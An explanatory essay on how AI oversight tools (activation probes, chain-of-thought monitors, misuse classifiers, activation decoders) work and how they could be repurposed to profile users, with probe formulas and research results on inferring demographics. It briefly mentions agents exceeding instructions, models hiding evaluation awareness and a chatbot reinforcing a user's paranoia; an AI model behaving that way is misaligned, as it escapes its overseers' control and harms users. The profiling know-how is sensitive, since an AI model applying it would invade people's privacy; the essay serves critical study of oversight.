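# Scope creep in AI oversight tools: can monitors built for models be turned on people, and what would prevent it?

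## What are AI oversight tools, and how can their purpose expand?

AI oversight tools are programs that monitor an AI model's internal activity, its reasoning, its outputs or how people use it, to detect unsafe behaviour or misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that run large language models apply these tools to live conversations. There are three main kinds. Probes read the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Behavioural classifiers sort messages, sessions or accounts into categories such as "policy violation" or "under 18".

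All of these tools process what people type. A company could therefore use them, or the records they produce, to learn about those people, such as who is about to cancel a subscription or which employee is unhappy. Scope creep is the expansion of a tool or its data beyond its original purpose.

### One message through a monitored system

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent, a model that can run commands as well as write text, to find and fix whatever is stopping colleagues from logging in to the payroll system. The employee pastes in a server log containing the colleagues' names and the times of their failed logins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes the model's monitoring in enough detail to trace most of the path such a message would take.

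The software first cuts the text into tokens, pieces of about a word or less. For every token, each layer of the model's neural network then computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, and the model produces its answer from them. A probe acts at this point. The simplest type, the linear probe, is a small classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out how Google DeepMind trains probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers label a set of prompts as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and save the activations x from one middle layer. Training then finds the weights w and the offset b that best reproduce the labels. For a new prompt of n tokens, the linear probe raises a flag if

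σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ) > τ

where σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already has to compute. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built were more elaborate than the linear one, but still cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as asking a language model to judge the same prompt. Sending the uncertain 8% of cases to such a model brought the error rate below that of either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Probes are also quick. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that a probe can score every token as the model works and flag harm in the middle of an answer. OpenAI uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in its higher-risk cases. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful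 content is coming, the system holds back the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.

Next, the agent writes out its chain of thought, reasoning that the user wants the logins to work, that the log points to an expired certificate, and that replacing it takes administrator rights. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model that reads this text, usually with the rest of the session, and flags problems. OpenAI's version reads the reasoning along with the agent's actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or making destructive changes that nobody requested. In serious cases it can pause or end the conversation, but it runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

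Behavioural classifiers score the messages themselves. OpenAI, for example, scans all conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether the content touches on cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A log full of failed logins could easily reach the second tier, since defenders and attackers ask similar questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the preceding models, the two tiers together caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set, and 94.8% of those in biology.

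If the agent seems to be misbehaving, a business customer's security team, who in this example are the employee's co-workers, can receive an alert. If the problem is suspicious use and the account passes a set threshold, OpenAI may escalate the account to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these reviewers look at the flagged content, the conversation around it and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time.

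Prompts and outputs end up in stored logs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs of the company's most capable models. The rule applies even to business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers some of them a temporary exemption. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the company's systems flag a chat on a consumer account as violating the usage policy, it keeps the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same periods to workplace accounts.

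### Overseeing a model and overseeing a person

Everything the tools handled on that route was either the employee's own text or something that the model had derived from it. A probe that runs on a prompt is classifying the prompt, and Kramár and colleagues in fact tested theirs on users' inputs alone. The chain of thought restates the request and often guesses at the reason for it. Even a monitor that is interested only in the agent has to work out what the user wanted, because it cannot otherwise tell whether the agent went too far. (Whether activations also give away facts about users that they never typed is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

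Monitoring for misuse is directed at people from the start, because misuse is something a customer does, while a misaligned agent is a fault in the product. OpenAI says its automated systems "analyze user content and behavior", and its enforcement rules mention signs of malicious intent and patterns of escalation. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier to each of its users. This lets OpenAI trace behaviour to one person and act against them without affecting the app's other users, but it also creates a record for each individual.

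The safety case for following people over time is strong. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's defences. Each variation may look like an isolated oddity, and the attack becomes clear only when someone compares the requests. But a system that links a person's requests and infers intent from them is already close to profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

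The line between the two kinds of oversight is blurred, but one practical way to tell them apart is by where the verdict ends up. A verdict that only stops a conversation concerns that session, while one attached to an account stays with its owner in later sessions. Which of these is possible depends largely on identifiers. When requests reach OpenAI through its API without a persistent conversation identifier, the misalignment monitor can still raise alerts, but OpenAI cannot join the requests into one history.

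### Function creep and ordinary change

Most of the literature uses the term "function creep". Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an entry in the AI Now Institute's lexicon of AI terms, treats "scope creep" as a common alternative and gives the example of a company that installs a system to control who may enter its grounds. The company later uses the same system to track attendance, or to check during the Covid-19 pandemic whether workers wear masks and keep their distance.

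Software often gains functions, and people rarely object to changes such as a spellchecker adding a language. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) examines how function creep differs from this kind of innovation, noting that hundreds of publications a year use the term but none had analysed it. Koops defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. A change is transformative if it gives the system a different kind of job, and imperceptible as long as people take it for more of the same. An attendance report, for example, looks like one more printout from the door database, but it turns a security device into a management one. For Koops, a change is creep rather than innovation when nobody sufficiently acknowledges it as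 a transformation that calls for discussion.

OpenAI gave an example of announced expansion in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about a user that carry over from one conversation to later ones. A model writes them when it detects signs of a serious risk, and the company keeps them for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI added that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. That would be a considerable expansion of purpose, but the company named it in advance, so users and regulators can object before it happens. Koops's test leaves room for dispute about how much acknowledgement is enough, and a sentence near the end of a blog post provides little public discussion. European data protection law addresses changes of purpose through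 purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when collecting them.

Kornweitz argues that treating scope creep as an exception suggests a degree of control that nobody has. On this view, designers build algorithmic systems with repurposing in mind, and creep is how such systems operate. That seems a sensible default for forecasting, since anyone who installs a monitor should expect requests to use it for something else. It works less well as a definition, because if every reuse is creep, the word no longer distinguishes the reuses that somebody ought to stop.

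Kornweitz also describes a case that involved no reuse. The United Nations World Food Programme works with local partners in conflict areas to record aid recipients' biometric data. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics and defence company, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. According to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. By Koops's definition no creep had occurred, since the system did what it had done before, but the workers still had reason to be afraid. The case shows why it helps to distinguish three claims: that a tool could serve a second purpose, that someone has used it for one, and that people fear someone will.

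### Four things that can be reused

Retargeting means using an existing oversight tool to measure something else, here something about a person. For a probe, the method may need little change. Only the labels in the Google DeepMind recipe are specific to cyberattacks. If a product team replaced "harmful" and "harmless" with "cancelled" and "renewed", the same procedure would produce a probe for customer loyalty, provided that the activations hold the information. The software that runs probes can be just as general. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that runs probes on live traffic and comes with no trained probes of its own. The operator names the layers, the token positions and the probe in a short configuration file. In one mode, the probe adds no delay to the answer, so a user would notice nothing.

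Older data analysis techniques also spread to new purposes. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes a passage from Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut* about an analyst who recommended fighting terrorism with the techniques used to score credit, detect fraud and predict which customers will switch phone companies. Technical limits make probes harder to repurpose. OpenAI has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A new purpose therefore needs its own labels and tests, although a team that skipped the tests would still get a score for every user.

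Stored data can be reused without building a new tool. Anthropic's privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, lets users opt out of having their conversations used to train Anthropic's models. The opt-out does not cover conversations flagged for safety review by the company's systems, which Anthropic may use to improve detection, enforce its policies or advance safety research. These uses stay near the original purpose, and the policy discloses them. Litigants would want the same logs because what an opponent typed may be evidence in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. In the payroll example, the logs would also contain the names of colleagues who never used the agent.

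Flags can be passed on without the conversations that triggered them. Under Anthropic's retention periods, a score may be kept five years longer than the chat needed to check it. Flags also affect how people are treated later. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists past or repeat violations among the factors in its enforcement decisions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts the company considers higher-risk get a model that refuses more cybersecurity requests, and its monitors take in more context about high-risk users. These are safety uses, but a manager considering someone for promotion might also find the label convenient, and would be less likely to know that the system, as OpenAI acknowledges, sometimes flags legitimate work.

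The access path is the route by which a person can open a private session. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations of the company's covered models. A small group of approved reviewers can do so under set conditions, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. At OpenAI, reviewers who open a flagged conversation judge whether it breaks the company's rules and also whether the user may commit an act of violence. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI has announced this use publicly. It also shows how easily an access path takes on a second function, because once staff can open sessions for one reason, adding another requires only a new rule. Police forces have an obvious interest in what that rule permits. Employers may also get an access path. Anthropic planned to introduce, in phases from autumn 2026,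 an arrangement that lets business customers keep the retained monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic designed it for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it hard to leave such data with an outside company, and in a workplace the employer would then hold the data.

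## Can a probe built to watch a model reveal who its user is?

A probe can do this up to a point under laboratory conditions. Researchers have trained probes to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. These probes are right more than 90% of the time on artificial conversations but are much less accurate on real ones. Even on the artificial conversations, a program that only counts words and letter sequences does about as well. Even so, such probes are easy to make.

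### One activation vector, many probes

Google DeepMind's linear probe for cyberattacks averages w·xⱼ over all the tokens of a prompt. Averaging the activations first and then applying w gives the same number, so a single vector h can stand for the whole message. (Some probes take h from the last token alone.) The formula then shortens to

score = σ(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w and adds up the products. The offset b shifts that total up or down, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

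Each training message i has an activation vector hᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the message has the property and 0 if it does not. Training starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score pᵢ for every message, and then adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

−[ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

This quantity is close to zero when a score matches its label, and very large when a confident score is wrong. Each example changes w in proportion to (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ, so w moves towards that example's activations if the score was too low and away from them if it was too high. After many rounds, w points in the direction that best separates the two groups. Training a probe does not change the model itself.

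Take a toy model whose activation vectors have only three numbers, and a message with h = (2, −1, 0.5). A safety team has trained a probe for harmful requests, with weights (1.5, 0.5, −1) and offset −4. Its score for the message is

σ(3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 4) = σ(−2) ≈ 0.12

so the system raises no flag. Another team has trained a probe for "user is a minor", with weights (0.5, −1.5, 1) and offset −1. From the same h it gets

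σ(1 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 1) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88

Computing the second score took three multiplications and required neither the text of the message nor another run of the model. Real vectors are longer, but the computation is still small. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta in which h has 3,072 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about six kilobytes per message, and each further probe takes about three thousand multiplications. An operator that keeps h can also score old messages with probes built later.

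A stored vector works only with probes trained on the same layer of the same model. Labeling the data is usually the most expensive part of making a new probe, but a language model can do it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, one judged which passages counted as misuse. A company could likewise have a language model guess users' ages, or take the ages from its account records.

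### Probes trained on invented users

Much of the later research builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, which Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard published in 2024. They wanted to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, so that they would know the user's demographics in each conversation. They then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta.

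Garg (2026) describes two versions of these probes in *How High Is 0.6?*, a reanalysis of several well-known probing studies. For the "reading" probes, the researchers added a prompt asking the model about the user and took the activations from that point. These probes were right in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the attribute. The "control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message and were right in 91% to 96%. The control probes are the better guide to retargeting, because a safety monitor uses activations from ordinary conversations, without an added question about the user.

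The researchers showed the results to the user on a dashboard, but an administrator who saw the same numbers would have a profile of that user.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open-weight chatbots, which anyone can download and run. They also tested probes trained only on invented users on Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender. The probes identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time, which suggests that they had learned more than the mannerisms of role-playing models. But the poster that reports this figure gives no baseline. If three quarters of the commenters were men, always guessing "male" would be right 75% of the time. Reddit is also a favourable setting because people there often write about their own lives, while a chatbot user asking for a spreadsheet formula may reveal much less.

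Chen and colleagues also conclude that the internal "User Model" their probes detect plays a causal role in the chatbot's responses. When they shifted a model's activations along a probe's weight vector, its replies to 120 requests changed in the same way as when the prompt stated the user's attributes outright. As they gradually raised the signal for socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested changed step by step.

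Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to build demographic probes. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot treats poorer users worse needs to detect which users the chatbot infers to be poor. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), for example, used trained probes to steer models back towards the identity a user had stated. A fairness team that deploys such a tool has already done most of the work of building a profiler, including collecting the labels.

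### Stereotypes and stray cues

What these probes measure is less clear than their accuracy suggests. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández point out that the models playing users in the dashboard study conveyed an attribute mostly through stereotypes. A probe could therefore score well by learning the stereotypes. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem themselves and dropped a non-binary category after finding that the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

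Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, instead trained their probes on 2,500 prompts they had written, in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Each prompt also mentioned someone else with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes had to learn which attributes were the user's. The researchers then applied the probes to users who revealed only a name, a job or a taste.

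In Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames common among Black Americans from those common among white Americans with an AUC of 0.984. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) When a user mentioned a job, the gender score tracked the actual share of women in that occupation, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The class score tracked actual wages less closely, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

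Those results are strong evidence about associations but much weaker evidence about people. A census table would link first names to gender without a language model, and a male nurse would get the score associated with nursing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used only synthetic prompts and leave open whether the findings apply to ordinary use.

A model may stereotype users even after they state their gender. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three open models. In some conversations, the user stated a gender at the start and then brought up interests that people associate with another, as when a man asks about clothing design. All three models drifted towards the gender stereotype. An operator relying on such a probe would therefore record the wrong gender for people who do not fit the stereotype, even when they had told the chatbot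 the truth.

*What gives you away*, a replication on Llama-3.2-3B, shows how small the cues can be. Its gender probe gave neutral messages a score of 0.94 for "male". "As a dad of three" raised the score to 0.996, while "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 0.50. The raw score, w·h + b, was 2.75 for neutral messages, and the two phrases moved it by the same amount in opposite directions, to 5.5 and 0. So part of the error comes from the offset, b. An operator could subtract 2.75 from b, which would lower the score for "mum of three" to about 0.06.

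No offset would remove the probe's sensitivity to style. A single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female, and the predicted socioeconomic status in 25% of pairs. Typos lowered the education estimate. In the replication, new probes trained on three larger models showed much the same pattern of cues, although the effects varied in size.

*It's How You Ask* found a similar pattern in the same small model. Its probes distinguished a writing style associated with women from one associated with men 98.8% of the time, but predicted the gender of the name at the end of the message only 71.7% of the time.

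### How much the wording gives away

One way to test whether the probes respond to wording is to classify the wording directly, without the language model. Garg did this with the conversations released with the dashboard study. The classifier uses the frequencies of single words, pairs of words and short runs of letters, giving more weight to rarer ones. It has no pretrained knowledge of language. Garg trained it on most of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

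| Attribute | Guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the margin of error of the wording classifier's, and every control probe scores slightly below the classifier. Accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.98 using the users' turns alone, so the result did not depend on the chatbot's replies. The last column shows that accuracy fell by 6 to 16 points when a different model played the user, so part of what the classifier had learned was the original model's writing style.

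Garg calls the wording score a floor, and measures how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

U = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For gender, the reading probe is about a quarter of the way from the floor to a perfect score. But the floor and a perfect score are only eight points apart, so a difference of a point or two changes U a lot. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison instead.

Other probes pass the same test. Garg also looked at earlier work on whether models represent the truth of a statement, in which researchers trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations. Wording learned from the first task gave an accuracy of 0.49 on the second, about the same as guessing, while the probes scored 0.97. Activations can evidently hold information that word counts miss.

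As Garg acknowledges, the dashboard data cannot show whether the model forms a picture of its user. The role-playing models wrote each conversation to display a user attribute, so the label is visible in the text. Finding out would take conversations in which the wording does not give the attribute away.

### Real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions a company would face. It uses two collections of English conversations between chatbots and real people who had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset contributed 26,521 conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States.

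The researchers first had a large model, Kimi K2.6, read the PRISM conversations and choose one answer for each attribute. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct answers when every question has exactly one answer.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the commonest group | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
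| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Kimi was right about ethnicity 68.4% of the time, but answering "white" every time would have done better. It beat always guessing the most common group only on gender and English proficiency. It never placed anyone in the group aged 55 and over.

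The researchers then tested linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept each participant's conversations together when splitting the data, so that a probe could not succeed by matching a participant to examples from its training set. They scored the probes with macro-averaged F1, which gives rare groups as much weight as common ones. The best scores were around 0.4 when a probe had to choose among all the groups, and about 0.7 when it chose between two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 0.5. Many of those pairs were extremes, such as people aged 18 to 24 against people over 55, which made the task easier. Still, the probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, and they did best on English proficiency.

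Some of this signal may come from what people talk about. In PRISM, younger participants discussed job searches more often, and women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often. A probe for age could therefore be partly detecting talk about job searches.

A score of 0.7 would be a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Suppose 5% of 10,000 users have an attribute, and a probe correctly classifies 70% of the users who have it and 70% of those who don't. The probe would flag 350 of the 500 users who have the attribute, along with 2,850 who don't, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. An advertiser might still profit from such a signal, because a wrong guess costs almost nothing, but a manager looking for one particular employee would mostly find the wrong people.

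The study may also understate what a determined operator could do. In about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations, participants began with a prompt supplied by the organisers, which left less room for personal detail. Kimi ran with its reasoning mode off to save money, and the probed models were small. Most importantly, each prediction used a single conversation, while a chatbot company or an employer may have hundreds from the same person. If a probe were right 70% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over nine conversations would be right 90% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because errors would repeat. For example, a man whose emojis mislead the probe in one conversation would probably use them in others. None of the studies described here measures this gain.

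They also provide little evidence about the attributes an employer would care about most, because they all concern demographics, and sometimes mood. High scores for age or gender do not show whether activations reveal that somebody intends to resign.

### What a probe adds to reading the text

There is a theoretical limit on what a probe can find. Garg cites the data-processing inequality, according to which no representation carries more information about a target than the input it came from. If T is the user's attribute, x is everything the model received and h is what it computed from x, then

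I(T; h) ≤ I(T; x)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A probe on a chatbot's activations therefore cannot uncover a fact of which the input holds no trace. What the model can do is make the traces easier to use. It knows from its training which names are common among women, for example, and may encode that knowledge in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, whereas a word counter has to learn every name from its own examples.

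Whether this gives probes a practical advantage in profiling is unknown. They had none on the dashboard data. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues tested both a text-reading model and probes on real conversations, but they used different models and different scores for the two, so their results don't show which method is better. There is no evidence yet that someone who has the text of a conversation also needs a probe to profile the user.

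Besides the latest message, the input can include any earlier conversation or stored memory that the system places before the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, and that in 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to refer to all past conversations. A request for a recipe could then produce activations that reflect a name the user typed months earlier, though a reviewer who looked only at the request would see nothing personal in it.

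With voice, too, the visible text is only part of the input. Sepanta and Brutti (2026), in *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, study systems that process speech in several stages, and warn that a speaker's age, gender, accent and emotional state may remain recoverable from the intermediate representations. A transcript leaves most of that out. A company that deleted the recordings and kept the transcripts would know less about its users, but the reduction might be much smaller if it also kept the activations.

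Probes also bypass refusals. Kimi declined to answer for 530 of the PRISM conversations, mostly those on controversial topics. Some of the models that Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández tested would not state a user's demographics when asked, although probes could recover them from the activations. Training a model to refuse questions about its users changes what it writes, but does not stop someone with access to the activations from applying a probe to them.

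Probes take little compute, but so does Garg's word counter, which might serve just as well for a single question in a single language. A probe's main advantage is that it saves organisational effort. Kramár and colleagues credit a Google workstream with adding probes to production deployments of Gemini, so Google already has the software to extract activations from live traffic. Adding a demographic probe to such a system would mean loading one more set of weights. Nobody would have to send a new copy of the conversation to another team, which often prompts somebody to ask about the purpose.

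Storing activations increases the risk, because they look anonymous but are not. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from the hidden states (another name for activations) of several open-weight models with nearly perfect accuracy. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, by Dong, Meng and colleagues, also challenges the assumption that a model's internal states can't be turned back into its input. A single averaged vector holds less information than the activations for every token, so it should be harder to reverse. But a company that keeps the full set is keeping something close to the conversation itself. If its deletion policy covers only prompts and outputs, it could truthfully report that it had deleted a user's messages while it could still reconstruct them, or score them with a probe built after the user wrote them.

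The need for labelled examples still slows this kind of reuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* sets a goal of building probes that an operator could direct with a written description of the behaviour to detect, without training a new probe each time. This is meant to allow quick updates to safety policies, but an operator could also enter a description of a type of person.

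## Can monitors that take plain-language instructions be pointed at people?

Yes, and it can take as little as one new sentence in the instructions. Two kinds of oversight tool already accept their task in plain language. An activation decoder is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations or describe them in words. A prompted monitor is an ordinary language model given a transcript and told what to look for. It is much less certain how well either describes a person. On real conversations, a decoder built to read what a chatbot has inferred about its users got the user's gender right 61% of the time.

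A probe needs fresh labels and weights for each new question. With a decoder or a prompted monitor, the operator types the question.

### Putting questions to activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, set out the method that most later decoders follow. The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, the one whose activations it will read. Each training example begins with an instruction, such as "imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary request, such as a question about the colour of the sky. The target model processes both, and the researchers save its activations from a middle layer. Another language model writes questions and answers about the instruction, for example that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The decoder then receives the activations h and a question q, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

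−log p(r | h, q)

where r is the correct answer and p is the probability the decoder gives it. In many examples the researchers withheld the activations of the instruction itself. The decoder then had to work from the traces that the instruction had left in the activations of the request.

The decoder was trained on 16,732 examples, but it can also take questions that were not among them. Pan and colleagues contrast this with probes and similar methods, which only cover concepts chosen in advance. One of their sample questions is what biases the model has about the user.

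Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of several types so that the decoders could answer a wider range of questions. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, and new questions need no further training. In one test, the researchers used models that had learned to treat their user as always male or always female, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the decoder identified the gender more often than the other interpretability tools in the comparison. But each model had learned only one gender, so the test does not show that a decoder can tell one user from another.

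In another test, researchers trained a model on the tastes and countries of origin of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracle had to supply facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. These rates are too low to rely on, but they point to a risk for companies that fine-tune a model on internal documents. If a prompt included a colleague's name, an oracle could reveal facts from those documents that nobody had typed in the session.

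A question about a model and a question about its user can be worded almost identically. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They presented the two options in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the one mentioned last, and compared the scores for the two words. An operator could use the same procedure to ask, "Does the model believe the user is staying or leaving?"

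### What a chatbot believes about its user

The most direct evidence on such questions comes from the research organisation Transluce. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to expose beliefs that distort a model's behaviour, as when a chatbot infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's fears. Instead of simply asking the model what it believes, they asked it something whose answer depends on a trait of the user, such as where to renew a driving licence, and had a second model judge what the reply took for granted. A reply that names an office in Tokyo shows a "revealed belief" that the user lives in Japan.

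Their main dataset covers 80 kinds of user attribute, from gender to how often somebody exercises. In each example, a system prompt, the operator's instruction to the chatbot, states or hints at the attribute, and the user then asks a question that depends on it. The researchers kept only cases where the model's reply matched the attribute, which left 78,964 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version. They trained decoders on the activations from the user's message alone. They also trained decoders without six of the attributes, including religion, employment status and marital status, to test whether these could answer questions about attributes missing from their training data.

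The researchers also tested real conversations from PRISM, the collection in which participants reported their own demographics. The smaller model's decoder identified the user's gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The larger model's decoder was right in 47% of cases, compared with 26% or 6% for asking directly, depending on the form of the question. Always guessing the most common gender would be right about half the time on PRISM as a whole, so the smaller model's decoder was modestly better than that guess and the larger model's was no better. The 61% also comes from a favourable subset of conversations, in which two different follow-up requests had revealed the same belief.

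The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases. It is therefore better for overseeing the model than for learning about the person. Even a perfect decoder of this kind would repeat every mistake the model makes about its user.

Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on general-purpose data from Pan and colleagues, which was not designed for reading user attributes. It did about as well on PRISM as the specialised decoders, and it was nearly perfect on a set of stereotyped self-descriptions, such as a user saying they cannot start the day without kimchi stew. A company that has trained a general decoder for safety work may therefore be able to use it to infer user attributes without further training. Transluce has also published its datasets and trained decoders, so a company using those Llama models could start from them.

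A related Transluce project went in the opposite direction, from people to safety. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, added a step that compresses the activations before the decoder sees them. For each token, an encoder turns the activation vector a into a short list of concepts

c = TopK(W·a + b)

where W and b are learned, each entry of W·a + b measures how strongly one of 32,768 concepts is present, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest entries to zero. The decoder receives only these concepts and the question. The researchers first trained the system on web text and then taught the decoder to answer questions with Transluce's user data, using 78 of the 80 attributes. They went on to use it for oversight, asking whether the assistant was taking a secret shortcut, or what it was thinking about during a jailbreak. In one of the three jailbreaks, the decoder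 recognised the dangerous request half the time, while the other methods stayed below 30%. Most of this safety tool's practice in answering questions had been about people.

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its list has to work for any question. An operator could therefore store the lists for years and query them later. They would also take up little space. The model in the study has 4,096 numbers per token, or about eight kilobytes at two bytes each, whereas 16 concept numbers and their strengths would fit in 64 bytes.

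The same design offers some protection to the person being monitored, because people can inspect the few concepts the answer depends on. In one published example, the concepts relevant to identifying a user as male included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An employee disputing a verdict could point out that such names are weak evidence.

### Descriptions that nobody asked for

A natural language autoencoder does not even need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the target model. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that keep the error small:

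‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Their descriptions also brought up traits of the user that the context implied, such as gender or occupation.

These descriptions helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's real native language was Russian. To check, the researchers searched the descriptions from five such conversations for the names of languages, and found that the language the model would switch to appeared long before the switch. They later traced the fault to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

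The search had a legitimate purpose, but it retrieved a model's guess about where a person came from, and that guess was based on spurious cues. An operator who stored such descriptions could just as easily search them for the names of illnesses or rival employers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that software agents can search, cluster and summarise the descriptions in bulk, and they list "inferring user characteristics" among the tasks that future versions could be trained on.

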